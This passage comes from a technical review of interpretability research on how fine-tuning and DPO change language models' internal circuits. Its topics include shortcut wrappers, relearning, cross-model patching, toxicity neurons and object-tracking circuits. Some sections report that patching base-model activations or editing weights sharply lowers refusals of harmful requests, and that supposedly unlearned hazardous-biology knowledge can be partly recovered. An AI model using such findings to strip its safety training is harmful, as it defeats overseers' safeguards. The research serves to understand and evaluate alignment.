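Zeroing any single MLP block lowered accuracy in Qwen after either kind of training and in Phi-3.5 after amplification, so none of these models still had a harmful layer. The researchers say on the *PRAGWORLD* project page that the two methods significantly improve robustness, but they publish no comparison with models fine-tuned without the additions. Both methods keep the next-token loss, so ordinary fine-tuning may have produced some or all of the improvement.

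Amplification is the more informative of the two because it doesn't penalise the harmful layers, yet it still produced models in which no layer was harmful. The disappearance of harmful layers therefore doesn't show that training reduced their output. Strengthening useful computation elsewhere, or ordinary fine-tuning alone, could have the same result.

Suppression acts on the layers themselves, but a smaller output may not have a smaller effect, because later components may become more sensitive to it. The penalty also applies to the block's entire output, including any useful parts. At most, this experiment shows that researchers can impose suppression by adding a term that rewards it. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such term, so the result doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning works the same way.

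### A measurement that would decide

*PRAGWORLD* shows that training on synthetic conversations can make models considerably more reliable on handwritten ones, and that it changes the effect of removing single MLP blocks. Cross-model patching on the same models could show why. A researcher would copy the outputs of the seven harmful blocks from the fine-tuned Phi-3.5 into the starting model and record the margin separately for "yes" and "no" questions. The test would need conflict items for a specific cue, such as conversations that mention the oranges and the garage together when the oranges are elsewhere. It would also need matching items on which the cue should lead to a wrong "no".

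| Change during fine-tuning | Margin on "yes" questions | Margin on "no" questions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful blocks write a shortcut signal more weakly | rises on conflict items | rises on conflict items |
| Harmful blocks push less towards "no" | rises | falls |
| Other components grow stronger, harmful blocks stay the same | no change | no change |

Because the test copies outputs from several blocks at once, the researcher should also copy each block's outputs separately and repeat the test with seven other blocks. If the margin rises on conflict items, copying the blocks' weights would show whether the blocks themselves changed or only received different input from earlier layers.

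The final matrix, which turns the stream into logits, should be tested separately. Vashistha and colleagues applied LoRA to both this matrix and the layers, so fine-tuning could have altered the balance between "yes" and "no" after the last layer. Copying only the fine-tuned matrix into the starting model would measure that change. Asking the same questions with two written-out statements as options, as Song and colleagues did, would then show how many of the seven blocks still lower accuracy when the model doesn't have to answer "no".

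## Does computation that a fine-tuned model no longer shows survive inside it?

A component that no longer affects a model's answers may still perform its old computation, and a later change to the model could make that computation affect the answers again. Jain and colleagues ran an early test of this, released in 2023 and published in 2024. They tested their three explanations for why a behaviour disappears during fine-tuning, which were that fine-tuning slightly transforms the old capability, deletes it, or amplifies another one.

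These explanations are hard to tell apart in a large language model, because nobody has a complete list of what such a model can do. Jain and colleagues therefore used small transformers whose abilities they controlled. They built some with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into a transformer's weights, so they knew exactly which computation each model contained. They trained others, with about 3 million parameters, on strings of letters generated by a formal grammar, and set how often each skill came up during pretraining.

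### Counting one letter to get the count of another

In the main experiment, the grammar-trained model first learns to count how often a given letter appears in a string. Fine-tuning then trains it to count only the letter b. In a chosen share of the fine-tuning strings, there is exactly one more b than a. If every string has this property, the model can answer correctly with a shortcut, counting the a's and adding one. Any string without this property is a conflict item.

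Whether the model takes the shortcut depends partly on how well it could count b before fine-tuning. In one version, only 0.1% of the counting questions in pretraining were about b, and the model initially got 27.1% of such questions right. In another, the share was 30%, and it got 99.9% right. The table gives accuracy on conflict items after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning at a medium learning rate (the size of each update).

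| Fine-tuning strings with the fixed difference | b rare in pretraining | b common in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 100% |
| Half | 98.1% | 100% |
| 80% | 85.7% | 100% |
| All | 0% | 19.6% |

When all the fine-tuning strings had the fixed difference, both models scored 100% on new strings that also had it, so both would have appeared to count perfectly on an ordinary test. The model that could already count b still got 90.1% of the conflict items right after 1,000 steps. It gradually shifted to the shortcut later, long after its training answers were almost all correct.

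Fine-tuning creates the shortcut in this experiment, and the behaviour that disappears is counting a's. After fully correlated training, the first model's accuracy at giving the number of a's dropped from 100% to 17.5% on strings without the fixed difference.

### Wrappers

The model could hardly use the shortcut without still counting the a's somewhere. Jain and colleagues describe what it learned as

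fine-tuned answer = g(f(x))

where f(x) is the result of the old capability on the string x and g is a transformation that fine-tuning adds. Here f counts the a's and g adds one. They call g a wrapper if they can find it in specific components, often in the later half of the model, and if removing it brings the old capability back. A wrapper resembles disregard in the mistaken-user example, because the old signal is still there and later components treat it differently.

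To find the wrapper, the researchers estimated which neurons they should delete to reduce the model's error at counting a. After fine-tuning at a small learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the model's ability to count a, and accuracy at counting b fell. In a compiled model, deleting a single weight raised accuracy at counting a by more than 60%. This search used the old task's right answers, so it was bound to favour deletions that helped. But setting a few neurons to zero adds no computation, and it is hard to see how it could teach a model to count. The compiled model still gave a range of counts after the deletion, so the gain did not come from repeating one common answer.

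The researchers also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the number of a's from the residual stream after each block. In most cases the probes did about as well on the fine-tuned model as on the starting model. Probes show only that the information is present, but together with the deletions they are strong evidence that the old count survived.

Wrappers did not always form. A compiled model that trained on strings without the fixed difference learned to attend to the b's and count them, and deleting one weight no longer brought back the old count. If a model could already count b well, fine-tuning mostly amplified that skill. The outcome also depended on the learning rate. After a compiled model was fine-tuned at a rate of 0.01, further training at only 0.0001 restored the old capability. The clearest sign of deletion in these experiments came after fine-tuning at 0.1,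 when further training at 0.001 failed to restore the capability and the attention patterns behind the old count were distorted.

The wrapper result may not carry over to a shortcut that training works against. In the correlated data, counting the a's helps the model get the answer, so keeping that ability lowers the training loss. But when training includes a conflict item, following the shortcut on that item raises the loss.

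In another experiment, closer to that situation, the researchers trained the model to give the number of b's when the prompt asked for the number of a's, which made the old answer wrong. Probes could still read the number of a's in most cases, and the model relearned the old task about as quickly as after ordinary fine-tuning. Penalising an answer therefore did not remove the computation behind it, at least in a small model.

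A further experiment restored the old behaviour without any more training. During pretraining, three different tokens all meant "count", and two of them appeared only with the letter a. Fine-tuning on b used only the third. With that token in the prompt, the fine-tuned model could no longer count a's, but with either of the others it counted them perfectly, provided b had been common in pretraining. Fine-tuning had changed how the model responded to the third token but left the old capability accessible through the other two.

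### Relearning as a test

Jain and colleagues also trained the fine-tuned models on the old task again, a relearning test that they call reverse fine-tuning. The speed of recovery means little without a comparison, so they also trained a model that never had the capability:

speed-up = steps the comparison model needs ÷ steps the fine-tuned model needs

A speed-up well above 1 suggests that something useful survived. The comparison model had learned to count b but not a, and needed about 4,500 steps to count a perfectly. Models that were already good at counting b when fine-tuning began relearned to count a in 100 to 1,000 steps, a speed-up of 4.5 to 45. Models that had barely learned b needed about 3,000 steps, a speed-up of only 1.5. These ratios probably understate the advantage, because the comparison model reached perfect accuracy only at a larger learning rate. In the condition that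 most favours the shortcut, though, relearning is weaker evidence of survival than the deletions and probes are.

The researchers repeated the test on 91-million-parameter language models that write children's stories. In pretraining, these models learned to include a plot twist on request, and they were then fine-tuned not to. In one version, the fine-tuning data paired requests for a twist with stories that had none. The table compares that version with a model that saw no twist stories in pretraining. Both models were then trained on twist stories, and a classifier with 92% accuracy judged the results.

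| Steps of training on twist stories | Fine-tuned not to write twists | No twists in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The two models looked the same before retraining, but the first recovered much faster. This advantage had disappeared by 3,000 steps, so testing only at the end of retraining would miss it.

Fast relearning can also come from related components that the model uses for other tasks. Suppose a model never learned to follow a mistaken user, but has heads that copy option letters for many other tasks. A little training could connect those heads to the answer and quickly create the shortcut. The comparison models in these experiments partly control for this, since one could already count a different letter and the other had learned to write stories with different features. If the comparison were an untrained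 network, faster learning due to general skills would look like evidence that the old capability had survived.

Unlearning trains models to forget chosen information, but later training can bring that information back, depending on the data used. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes a case where forgotten answers returned after training on questions in the same format about different people or things, but not after training on text about the original people or things in another format. The questions did not contain the forgotten answers, so those answers must have survived in some form. A shortcut is harder to test this way because it is a rule rather than a particular fact, and any data where the cue predicts the answer can teach the rule from scratch.

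Retraining a model to detect leftover knowledge can itself teach the model that knowledge. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) points out that a model that never saw the removed data may gain some of that knowledge from fine-tuning on related material.

Slow relearning doesn't prove deletion either, because it can be slow just because fine-tuning has made the old behaviour very improbable. Luo and colleagues, who studied the loss of grammar rules, retrained their networks from many points in the fine-tuning run, and relearning took longer the later they started. For the lowest level of the grammar, a fine-tuned network needed more steps than one with random weights, which needed only a few. Fine-tuning had made the old rules very improbable, and retraining first had to undo that.

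The direction of the weight changes can help distinguish revival from new learning. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) erased concepts from networks that represent logical clauses, then fine-tuned them on unrelated clauses. The erased concepts could return after this fine-tuning. The weight change during recovery lay almost entirely along the line of the original erasure, which suggests that recovery mostly reversed the erasure. There is no particular reason to expect new learning from nearby features to follow that line.

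### Putting the starting model's activations back

Pretraining a second 7-billion-parameter model that lacks one capability is expensive, so for larger models researchers look for other signs that the computation survives. In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) ran a fine-tuned model and its starting model on the same text. They patched the whole residual stream after one layer from the starting model into the fine-tuned one, and kept doing so for every token of the answer.

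If patching the whole stream brings back the old behaviour, that is evidence that the later layers do not disregard the shortcut, just as when only the shortcut head is patched. But the patch replaces everything the early layers wrote, so it also brings back the old behaviour if fine-tuning strengthened the core evidence in those layers.

Sharma and Trivedi tested six pairs of base and fine-tuned models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on several behaviours, including sycophancy, which they measured as agreement with a user's stated view on questions of opinion. This is close to the mistaken-user shortcut, although such questions have no agreed right answer. Patching made the fine-tuned models more sycophantic. The old behaviour returned when the patch was 19% to 25% of the way through the layers in three models, and 46% to 60% of the way in the others. The many fine-tuned layers after the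 patch did not restore the fine-tuned behaviour.

The most detailed controls concern refusals of harmful requests. In Llama-2-7B, a patch after layer 10 reduced the share of refusals from 97% to 28%. With random noise of the same size, the share was 98%, so the disturbance alone can't explain the drop. Patching in activations from unrelated text produced gibberish. The original patch also did some damage, since 38% of responses were no real attempt to answer and only 34% complied with the request. The damage was smaller in Qwen2.5-7B, where a patch after layer 24 of 28 reduced refusals from 93% to 56% and only 3% of responses were degenerate.

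Even when a patch succeeds, fine-tuning may also have changed the later layers. To test this, Sharma and Trivedi also joined early fine-tuned layers to the later layers of the base model. For refusals in Qwen2.5-7B and Tülu-3-8B, the early fine-tuned layers were enough to produce the new behaviour, at about the same depth where the patch had removed it. For sycophancy in Llama-2-7B and Tülu-3-8B, no number of early fine-tuned layers brought the base model to the fine-tuned model's rate. The lower sycophancy of these fine-tuned models seems to need changes in both early and late layers.

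The original model's activations may also supply what the test is meant to find in the fine-tuned model. Sharma and Trivedi showed this with a model that other researchers had trained to forget knowledge about hazardous biology. On multiple-choice questions, it scored 31% by itself and 63% with activations patched in from the original model. A second test showed that the patch had carried over the original model's answer. Sharma and Trivedi gave the original model the same questions with the options in a different order, and the patched model chose the letter that was right for the original model's order 61% of the time and the letter that was right for its own order only 13% of the time.

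So they also looked for knowledge without using the original model. They computed a fixed adjustment from the unlearned model alone, and it raised that model's score from 31% to 49%. Guessing gives 25%, and the original model scores 65%. Random adjustments had no effect. Some of the knowledge had therefore survived, though the patch had made it look as if nearly all of it had.

### Which tokens carry the change

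Loos and Eberle swapped only the KV cache (the stored information about earlier tokens) and extended the patch one token at a time to see which positions mattered. Much of the effect came from a few tokens, including the markers that separate the parts of a chat and the last token before the answer. These tokens are the same in every training example, and fine-tuning can apparently store a general instruction in them, such as "answer in German", which the model then uses throughout its answer.

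In the study's sycophancy task, fine-tuning installed a shortcut by training models to endorse users' false claims about geography. The behaviour that might survive is the starting model's greater tendency to correct the user. Giving the fine-tuned models the starting model's cache for the prompt reduced endorsement, and also replacing the cache for the answer's tokens generally reduced it further. So part of the sycophancy arises while the model is writing its answer.

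The result depended heavily on the training method. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B models trained with LoRA endorsed 9% to 24% of the false claims when given the starting model's prompt cache, while those with all their weights fine-tuned at the same learning rate still endorsed 45% to 80%. The size of the updates may account for much of this difference, because for the habit of answering in German, full fine-tuning behaved like LoRA at a learning rate about eight times as high.

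### Behaviour that returns while the edit stays in place

If a researcher suppresses a behaviour by editing a model's weights and ordinary training later brings it back, the training may have undone the edit or produced the behaviour in another way. Glass, Tucker and colleagues tested which of these happens in five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, 2026). They edited the weights to make the models refuse harmful requests less often or give shorter answers, then trained the models further on general data. They did not test shortcuts.

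The edit reduced the average refusal rate from 90% to 6%. After supervised fine-tuning, the rate rose to 61%, although only about 0.1% of the training examples contained refusals. On average, the edit lost 69% of its effect. The same training barely changed the refusal rate of unedited models, so it did not simply make every model refuse more.

Fine-tuning reversed no more than 0.79% of the edit in any of the 20 training runs, and runs that restored more of the weights' former strength did not reliably restore more of the behaviour. The opposite happened with erased logical clauses, where recovery reversed the erasure along the same direction.

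The models probably kept most of what they needed to refuse, and training gave them a new way to use it. This looks like rerouting, but Glass and colleagues did not trace the new pathway or repeat the edit after fine-tuning to see whether the recovered behaviour still depended on the same internal signal. Training might instead have rebuilt the old signal in a new way. Measuring the weights alone can't rule this out, because a small change in them could have a large effect if it acts on the right inputs.

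The researchers also trained the edited models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that score well under a model of human preferences. The edit lost only 2% of its effect on refusals. This does not show that RLHF preserves edits better than supervised fine-tuning, because the two used different data and settings. The supervised data contained written refusals for the model to copy, while RLHF supplied only prompts and scores.

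### From toy models to large ones

In both small and large models, a behaviour can vanish while much of the computation behind it remains usable. Whether this happens depends on how strongly training changes the weights. Jain and colleagues' compiled model lost its counting ability when fine-tuned at a high learning rate. Sharma and Trivedi found something similar when they taught the base model Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests. After LoRA training, patching in the base model's activations halved the effect of the training at layers 12 to 20 of 32. After full fine-tuning on the same data, patching did so only at layer 30 or 31, or never, and at those layers the model mostly produced degenerate text. A claim that fine-tuning leaves old abilities intact therefore needs to specify the training method and the size of the updates.

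The evidence from large models is less direct. In the counting experiments, researchers knew what the old capability was, could compare with a model that had never had it, and could revive it by deletion without copying anything from the starting model. Most patching experiments lack these advantages. They show that later layers can still use an old signal, but usually not that early layers can still produce one. For toxicity after preference tuning, researchers could at least examine individual neurons.

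The idea of a compact wrapper carries over least well to larger models. In a model with 3 million parameters, deleting 5 to 15 neurons was enough to remove the wrapper. In Llama-2-7B, Sharma and Trivedi patched in the effect of up to four consecutive base layers, and the model still refused at least 94% of harmful requests. Patching eight consecutive layers could reduce this to 33%, but only in the first half of the network. In Qwen2.5-7B, patching eight layers left refusals at 88% or more. If fine-tuning puts a wrapper around an old behaviour in models of this size, the wrapper can span many layers, and a search through single neurons or layers could miss it.

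## Does preference tuning switch off the responsible neurons or work around them?

DPO can make a language model write much less toxic text, and researchers have traced the change down to individual neurons. This work bears on shortcuts only by analogy, because toxicity doesn't involve a misleading cue that stands in for a right answer. In both cases, though, the starting model contains components that push towards outputs the training penalises. Two papers give different accounts of what DPO does to such components, although they share an author, Andrew Lee, who is first author of the earlier one.

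### Which neurons are "toxic"?

An MLP block reads the residual stream x and adds up the contributions of thousands of neurons:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ mᵢ vᵢ, where mᵢ = φ(kᵢ · x)

Each neuron has a key vector k, which determines what input activates it, and a value vector v, which it writes into the stream in proportion to its activation m. In GPT-2, the function φ passes large positive inputs almost unchanged and turns negative inputs into values slightly below zero. Keys and values are weights, so they stay the same for every prompt, while the activation varies.

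Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for neurons that promote toxic text. They trained a linear probe on 561,808 comments labelled as toxic or non-toxic. Such a probe learns a single direction w and estimates

P(toxic) = σ(w · x̄ + b)

where x̄ is the final layer's stream, averaged over the tokens of the text, and b is a constant. In GPT-2 Medium, a version with 355 million parameters, the probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. The researchers then ranked all value vectors by their cosine similarity to w, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. Many of the top 128 favoured swear words and insults.

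As a check, the researchers subtracted one of these value vectors from the final layer's stream while the model was writing. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.305, so the vector's direction does affect toxicity. But the subtraction steers the model away from toxic words regardless of which components were promoting them, so it doesn't measure how much that neuron normally contributes.

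### Quieter neurons with almost the same weights

Lee and colleagues next trained GPT-2 Medium and Llama-2-7B with DPO on 24,576 pairs of continuations. GPT-2 wrote the preferred continuations normally and the rejected ones while the researchers steered it in the probe's toxic direction. Training lowered GPT-2's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. The weights hardly changed, including the toxic neurons' keys and values, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the weights before and after training. Those neurons could still write toxic content, but their activations dropped because the input they received had changed.

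The researchers attribute the drop to an offset δ, the difference between the two models' streams on the same prompt. A neuron with key k now receives

k · x(after) = k · x(before) + k · δ

so an offset that points away from k lowers the activation without any change to k. At layer 19, which contains one of the most toxic neurons, DPO had shifted the stream in a consistent direction, out of the region where that neuron activates.

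Lee and colleagues found that the offset builds up from tiny changes in earlier layers. Most of GPT-2's neurons are inactive on any given prompt, but φ gives them slightly negative activations instead of zero. DPO mostly moved their value vectors slightly opposite to the offset, and the negative activations reverse that direction. For example, if a value vector moves by −0.01 along the offset and the activation is −0.1, the neuron adds 0.001 to the offset. Each layer has 4,096 neurons, so these contributions can add up. In Llama-2, DPO instead shuts off the toxic neurons through their gates, a second set of weights that can block a neuron's output.

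Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypasses the toxic capability without removing it. To confirm this, they restored GPT-2's toxicity to its original level without further training, which shows that DPO hadn't deleted the capability. But they did it by amplifying toxic neurons, so the result doesn't show how much of DPO's effect came from reducing those neurons' activity.

They also conjecture that the weights changed so little because the training objective discourages departures from the reference model, and that this might be why they found no wrapper of the kind Jain and colleagues described. The low learning rate and short training run may be a simpler explanation for the small change. They trained GPT-2 with a learning rate of one millionth and stopped after about 6,000 pairs in batches of four, or about 1,500 updates. With the optimiser they used, each update moves a weight by roughly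 the learning rate, so a weight could move by only about 0.0015 in total, whatever the objective.

Evidence from other languages also supports the view that DPO makes toxic neurons less active. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained the multilingual model mGPT on the English pairs alone. Across 17 languages, the probability of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 46.8% to 3.9%, and the same 36 toxic neurons became less active in every language. When the researchers lowered these 36 activations directly, without DPO, average toxicity fell from 0.175 to 0.032. Changing a tiny fraction of the model's 196,608 neurons can therefore greatly reduce its toxicity. However, the researchers lowered the activations by a chosen amount, not to the level DPO had produced, so the experiment doesn't show how much of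 DPO's effect comes from these neurons.

### How much of the reduction comes from toxic neurons?

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) measured that share in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, using a form of cross-model patching. They trained four models with DPO on the same kind of pairs that Lee and colleagues used. In the original version of each model, they then set the toxic neurons' activations to the average values those neurons had after DPO. They report the resulting drop in the toxicity score as a share of the drop from DPO.

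The 256 neurons whose value vectors were most similar to the probe accounted for 23.9% of the reduction in GPT-2 Medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3.1% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. A stricter definition counted only neurons whose value vectors clearly promoted toxic words. These 3 to 59 neurons per model accounted for 0.4% to 19.7% of the reduction.

DPO reduces the activation of toxic neurons, and this accounts for a disproportionate share of the drop in toxicity, since 256 neurons are only 0.26% of the MLP neurons in GPT-2 Medium and 0.06% of those in Mistral. But most of the drop comes from elsewhere in the model. The toxic neurons' share may even be unusually high in GPT-2, because the rejected continuations came from steering GPT-2 itself in the toxic direction.

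The share of the reduction attributed to dampened toxic neurons also depends on the measure. Two earlier versions of this work calculated it from changes along the probe's direction instead of changes in toxicity scores. *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* reported 31.8%, and *Toxic Neurons Aren’t Enough to Explain DPO* reported 4.9%.

### Many small shifts in four groups

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues calculated how much every MLP neuron writes along the toxic direction:

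contribution = m × (v · w), with w scaled to length 1

A value vector with a positive v · w is toxic-aligned, and one with a negative v · w is anti-toxic. Activations can also be positive or negative. In the three newer models, about half of all neurons have a negative average activation, and in GPT-2 Medium 87% do. A neuron whose contribution falls belongs to one of four groups, depending on the signs of its v · w and its activation. The numbers here are invented.

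| Group | v · w | Activation before → after DPO | Contribution before → after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic-aligned, positive activation | 0.5 | 2.0 → 1.8 | 1.00 → 0.90 |
| Anti-toxic, negative activation | −0.5 | −0.10 → −0.08 | 0.05 → 0.04 |
| Toxic-aligned, negative activation | 0.5 | −0.10 → −0.12 | −0.05 → −0.06 |
| Anti-toxic, positive activation | −0.5 | 2.0 → 2.2 | −1.00 → −1.10 |

Yang and colleagues found that DPO shifted activations throughout the network. Depending on the model, the contribution to toxicity fell in 52% to 58% of neurons and rose in the rest. The increases offset most of the large total decrease, so the net drop in toxicity was much smaller. Lee and colleagues' account covers only the most toxic-aligned of the neurons whose contribution fell.

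They then patched the four groups into the starting models, adding one group at a time. The table shows their toxicity scores converted to shares of DPO's reduction.

| Neurons set to their post-DPO averages | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic-aligned, positive activation | 41% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| + anti-toxic, negative activation | 98% | 12% | 62% | 63% |
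| + toxic-aligned, negative activation | 105% | 41% | 74% | 85% |
| + anti-toxic, positive activation (all four groups) | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |

The first row is a harder test of the dampening account than the 256 neurons were. In Llama, the group contains about 61,000 neurons, yet setting all of them to their post-DPO averages produced only 3% of the reduction.

Patching all four groups lowered toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because the patch leaves out the neurons whose contributions rose. Leaving them out should have lowered toxicity in Llama and Gemma too, but there the patched models remained more toxic than the DPO models (0.278 against 0.241 in Llama and 0.260 against 0.245 in Gemma). Something outside the four groups must matter in those two models, possibly the attention heads, whose outputs this patch doesn't copy. The use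 of averages could also have changed the result in either direction.

Averaging alone can't explain the reduction in toxicity, though. When Yang and colleagues took the neurons whose contributions had risen and set them to their post-DPO averages, toxicity went up in all four models, from 0.545 to 0.853 in GPT-2 and from 0.496 to 0.536 in Llama.

A more serious problem is that the researchers chose which neurons to patch by the direction they had moved. If DPO had shifted every activation at random, about half of the neurons' toxic contributions would still have fallen, and patching only those neurons would lower the model's output along the toxic direction. This is plausible because the correlation between the size and direction of a neuron's shift and how toxic-aligned it was was almost zero (0.001 to 0.004), and Yang and colleagues themselves describe the shifts as largely random. The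 patching results show that the toxic direction matters and that small shifts are enough to change toxicity, but not that the four groups are separate mechanisms. A useful control would be to train the same models on preferences unrelated to toxicity, select the neurons whose toxic contributions happened to fall, and patch those.

Yang and colleagues also reduced toxicity without DPO. They took the 55% of neurons most similar to the probe and changed each one's activation by only 1%, in the direction that lowered its contribution. Toxicity fell to DPO's level in Llama and slightly or clearly below it in the other three models, although the models' output on ordinary prompts matched the reference text somewhat less well. Many tiny shifts are therefore enough to reduce toxicity. But the edit works differently from DPO, because it aligns every shift with the toxic direction, while DPO's shifts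 showed almost no such alignment.

### Is the change concentrated anywhere?

The effect of preference tuning looks more concentrated when neurons are selected by how much they changed instead of by how toxic they look. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make three models with about 7 billion parameters respond more safely to harmful prompts. They then took the 20,000 neurons whose activations had changed most, between 2.9% and 5.7% of the total, and patched those activations into the models from before DPO. This reproduced more than 90% of the safety improvement, while patching equally many random neurons from the same layers had no effect. The words that the top neurons promote had nothing to do with safety, so selecting neurons by those words would have missed them. However, the training method could only rescale activations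 inside MLP blocks, so it could not modify attention heads. A change across 20,000 neurons is also still widely distributed compared with a change in a few dozen toxic ones.

*Alignment is Localized* found that copying the residual stream from a tuned model into its base model had the largest effect in the middle layers, around layer 8 of 16. This is weak evidence because it comes from 80 preference pairs and one pair of models, and the tuned model was a general instruction-tuned model whose training included more than DPO. The result is also consistent with a change spread across many neurons, since thousands of small changes in earlier layers can reach their full effect at one depth.

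Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *D-STEER* that DPO steers a model's activations along a small number of directions without changing its internal beliefs. This resembles the offset Lee and colleagues described. Such a shift can be simple in the residual stream even if no small set of neurons produces it.

### Suppression or rerouting?

DPO suppresses the toxic neurons' activations. Lee and colleagues call this a bypass because the cause lies upstream, in a residual stream that no longer activates the neurons, so both terms describe the same change. Copying a toxic neuron's activation between the original and tuned models would transfer the change at that neuron, while copying its weights should transfer almost nothing.

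Across the whole network, whether DPO suppresses toxic neurons or works around them seems to depend on the model. Neurons in the first two groups added to toxicity before DPO and add less afterwards, which is suppression. Neurons in the other two groups already reduced toxicity and now reduce it more, which is rerouting through a stronger competing pathway. In GPT-2, patching the first two groups produced 98% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, so suppression alone could nearly account for it. In Llama, patching the same two groups produced 12%, and most of the reduction appeared only with the other two patched.

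This division may depend on the fixed order in which the researchers added the groups. In Llama, all four groups reduced the toxic contribution by similar amounts, yet the gain from each added group grew from 3 to 44 percentage points. The last group may matter most, or toxicity may fall sharply only once the combined shift is large enough. In the second case, patching the toxic neurons alone would also understate their importance. Restoring their original activations in the DPO model would test this, as would adding the groups in reverse order.

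The labels also depend on the assumption that a neuron carries a toxic signal that training can weaken or oppose. That is plausible for a neuron that promotes insults, but less so for the tens of thousands whose value vectors happen to point slightly towards or away from the probe. Whether a value vector counts as toxic-aligned or anti-toxic also depends on the probe. When Yang and colleagues used three toxic directions in GPT-2 instead of one, covering strong swear words, milder insults and sexual terms, 74.7% of value vectors were toxic-aligned on at least one and anti-toxic on another.

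DPO's effect on toxicity is therefore better described as a distributed shift that partly weakens toxic signals and partly strengthens the signals that counteract them. Other preference-tuning methods may work differently. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods in three model families and found that changes to internal representations depended on both the method's objective and the model's architecture.

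A study of shortcuts could easily miss a distributed shift. Suppose DPO trains a model not to follow the mistaken user, and 4,000 neurons each move the margin by 0.001 towards the right answer. The margin rises by 4 points, enough to correct most answers, but no test of a single neuron would detect the change. If the researcher examined only the shortcut head and found it unchanged, the result would look like ordinary rerouting through a competing pathway not yet found. Patching all the neurons that had favoured the user's answer, and separately all those that had opposed it, would show how much of the 4 points came from each group.

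## When fine-tuning improves a skill, does it use the same circuit?

Fine-tuning can stop a model from following a shortcut by making it better at the task itself, so that the evidence for the right answer outweighs the cue. It might do this by strengthening the circuit that already performs the skill or by building a new one. Researchers have looked for both in skills such as keeping track of objects, completing sentences and doing arithmetic. These experiments don't involve shortcuts, but they show how training changes the kind of circuit that competes with a shortcut.

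### A circuit for keeping track of objects

Prakash and colleagues reported an early case of circuit reuse in 2024. Their prompts list the contents of seven boxes and end just before naming what one of them holds, as in "The key is in Box F, the cup is in Box Q, ... Box F contains the". LLaMA-7B, a base model from 2023, completed these prompts correctly 66% of the time. Vicuna-7B, a version fine-tuned on conversations, scored 67%. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, two versions fine-tuned only on arithmetic, both scored 82%.

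Using path patching, the researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads in LLaMA-7B. The heads form four groups that work one after another:

- Structure Reader heads act where the text first mentions the box, and collect information about the surrounding phrase.
- Position Detector heads act where the question repeats the box's letter, and work out where in the list the object stands.
- Position Transmitter heads carry this position to the last token.
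- Value Fetcher heads use the position to attend to the object and copy it to the output.

To find out what the two middle groups of heads pass on, the researchers copied the heads' outputs from a prompt about the third box into a prompt about the first box, which had different letters and objects. The model then tended to name the third object in the first-box prompt. These heads therefore carry a position, not the name of an object or the letter of a box.

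The researchers next tested whether the fine-tuned models use the same 72 heads. They replaced the output of each head outside this set with its average and left the MLP blocks active.

| Model | Accuracy, all heads | Accuracy, only the 72 heads | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat-7B | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | 82% | 72% | 88% |

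Random circuits of the same size scored about zero, so the old circuit clearly still works in the fine-tuned models. But less of the improvement comes from the old circuit than the last column suggests, because most of that accuracy was there before fine-tuning. In Goat-7B, the full model's accuracy rose by 16 points, while the accuracy of the 72 heads alone rose by 7, and the other 9 points required more heads. When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits from scratch in the two arithmetic models, they found circuits of 175 heads that included roughly all of the original 72. The added heads did the same jobs as the old ones, so fine-tuning kept the method and more than doubled the number of heads using it.

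In cross-model patching, copying the outputs of the Value Fetcher heads from either arithmetic model into LLaMA-7B raised its accuracy to the fine-tuned level. However, these heads perform the last step in the circuit, so their outputs also reflect any improvement in earlier steps. Copying the Position Transmitter outputs also raised accuracy substantially, so at least some of the improvement arises before the last step. Copying weights instead of outputs could show which heads fine-tuning changed.

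### Stronger heads and reversed heads

Training directly on a task can strengthen its circuit much more. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small on 6,360 sentences for indirect object identification, where the model has to complete a sentence with the name that appears only once. They searched for the circuit again at seven points in training. The average margin between the right name and the repeated one rose from 3.55 before training to 11.56 after three passes through the data and 26.83 after 100. Heads that had joined the circuit during training contributed about 2.2 points of the margin after three passes and 0.4 after 100, so the original heads produced nearly all of the final margin.

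After fine-tuning, some name mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, attended less to the wrong name and wrote the right one more strongly. Backup heads also began to work as regular name movers. One backup head's direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8 after three passes.

The heads that push against the right name also grew stronger, and stayed strong even after long training. This matters for shortcuts because it shows that rewarding the right answer during training doesn't necessarily weaken components that oppose it.

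Chhabra and colleagues also trained the model on corrupted sentences. In one set, the final name was a random one that did not appear earlier in the sentence. After three passes over this set, the correct name still scored slightly higher than the next name in an example prompt (logits of 21.70 and 21.40), but the name movers no longer copied it. The researchers traced this to heads that normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name. After this training, those heads steered them away from both names.

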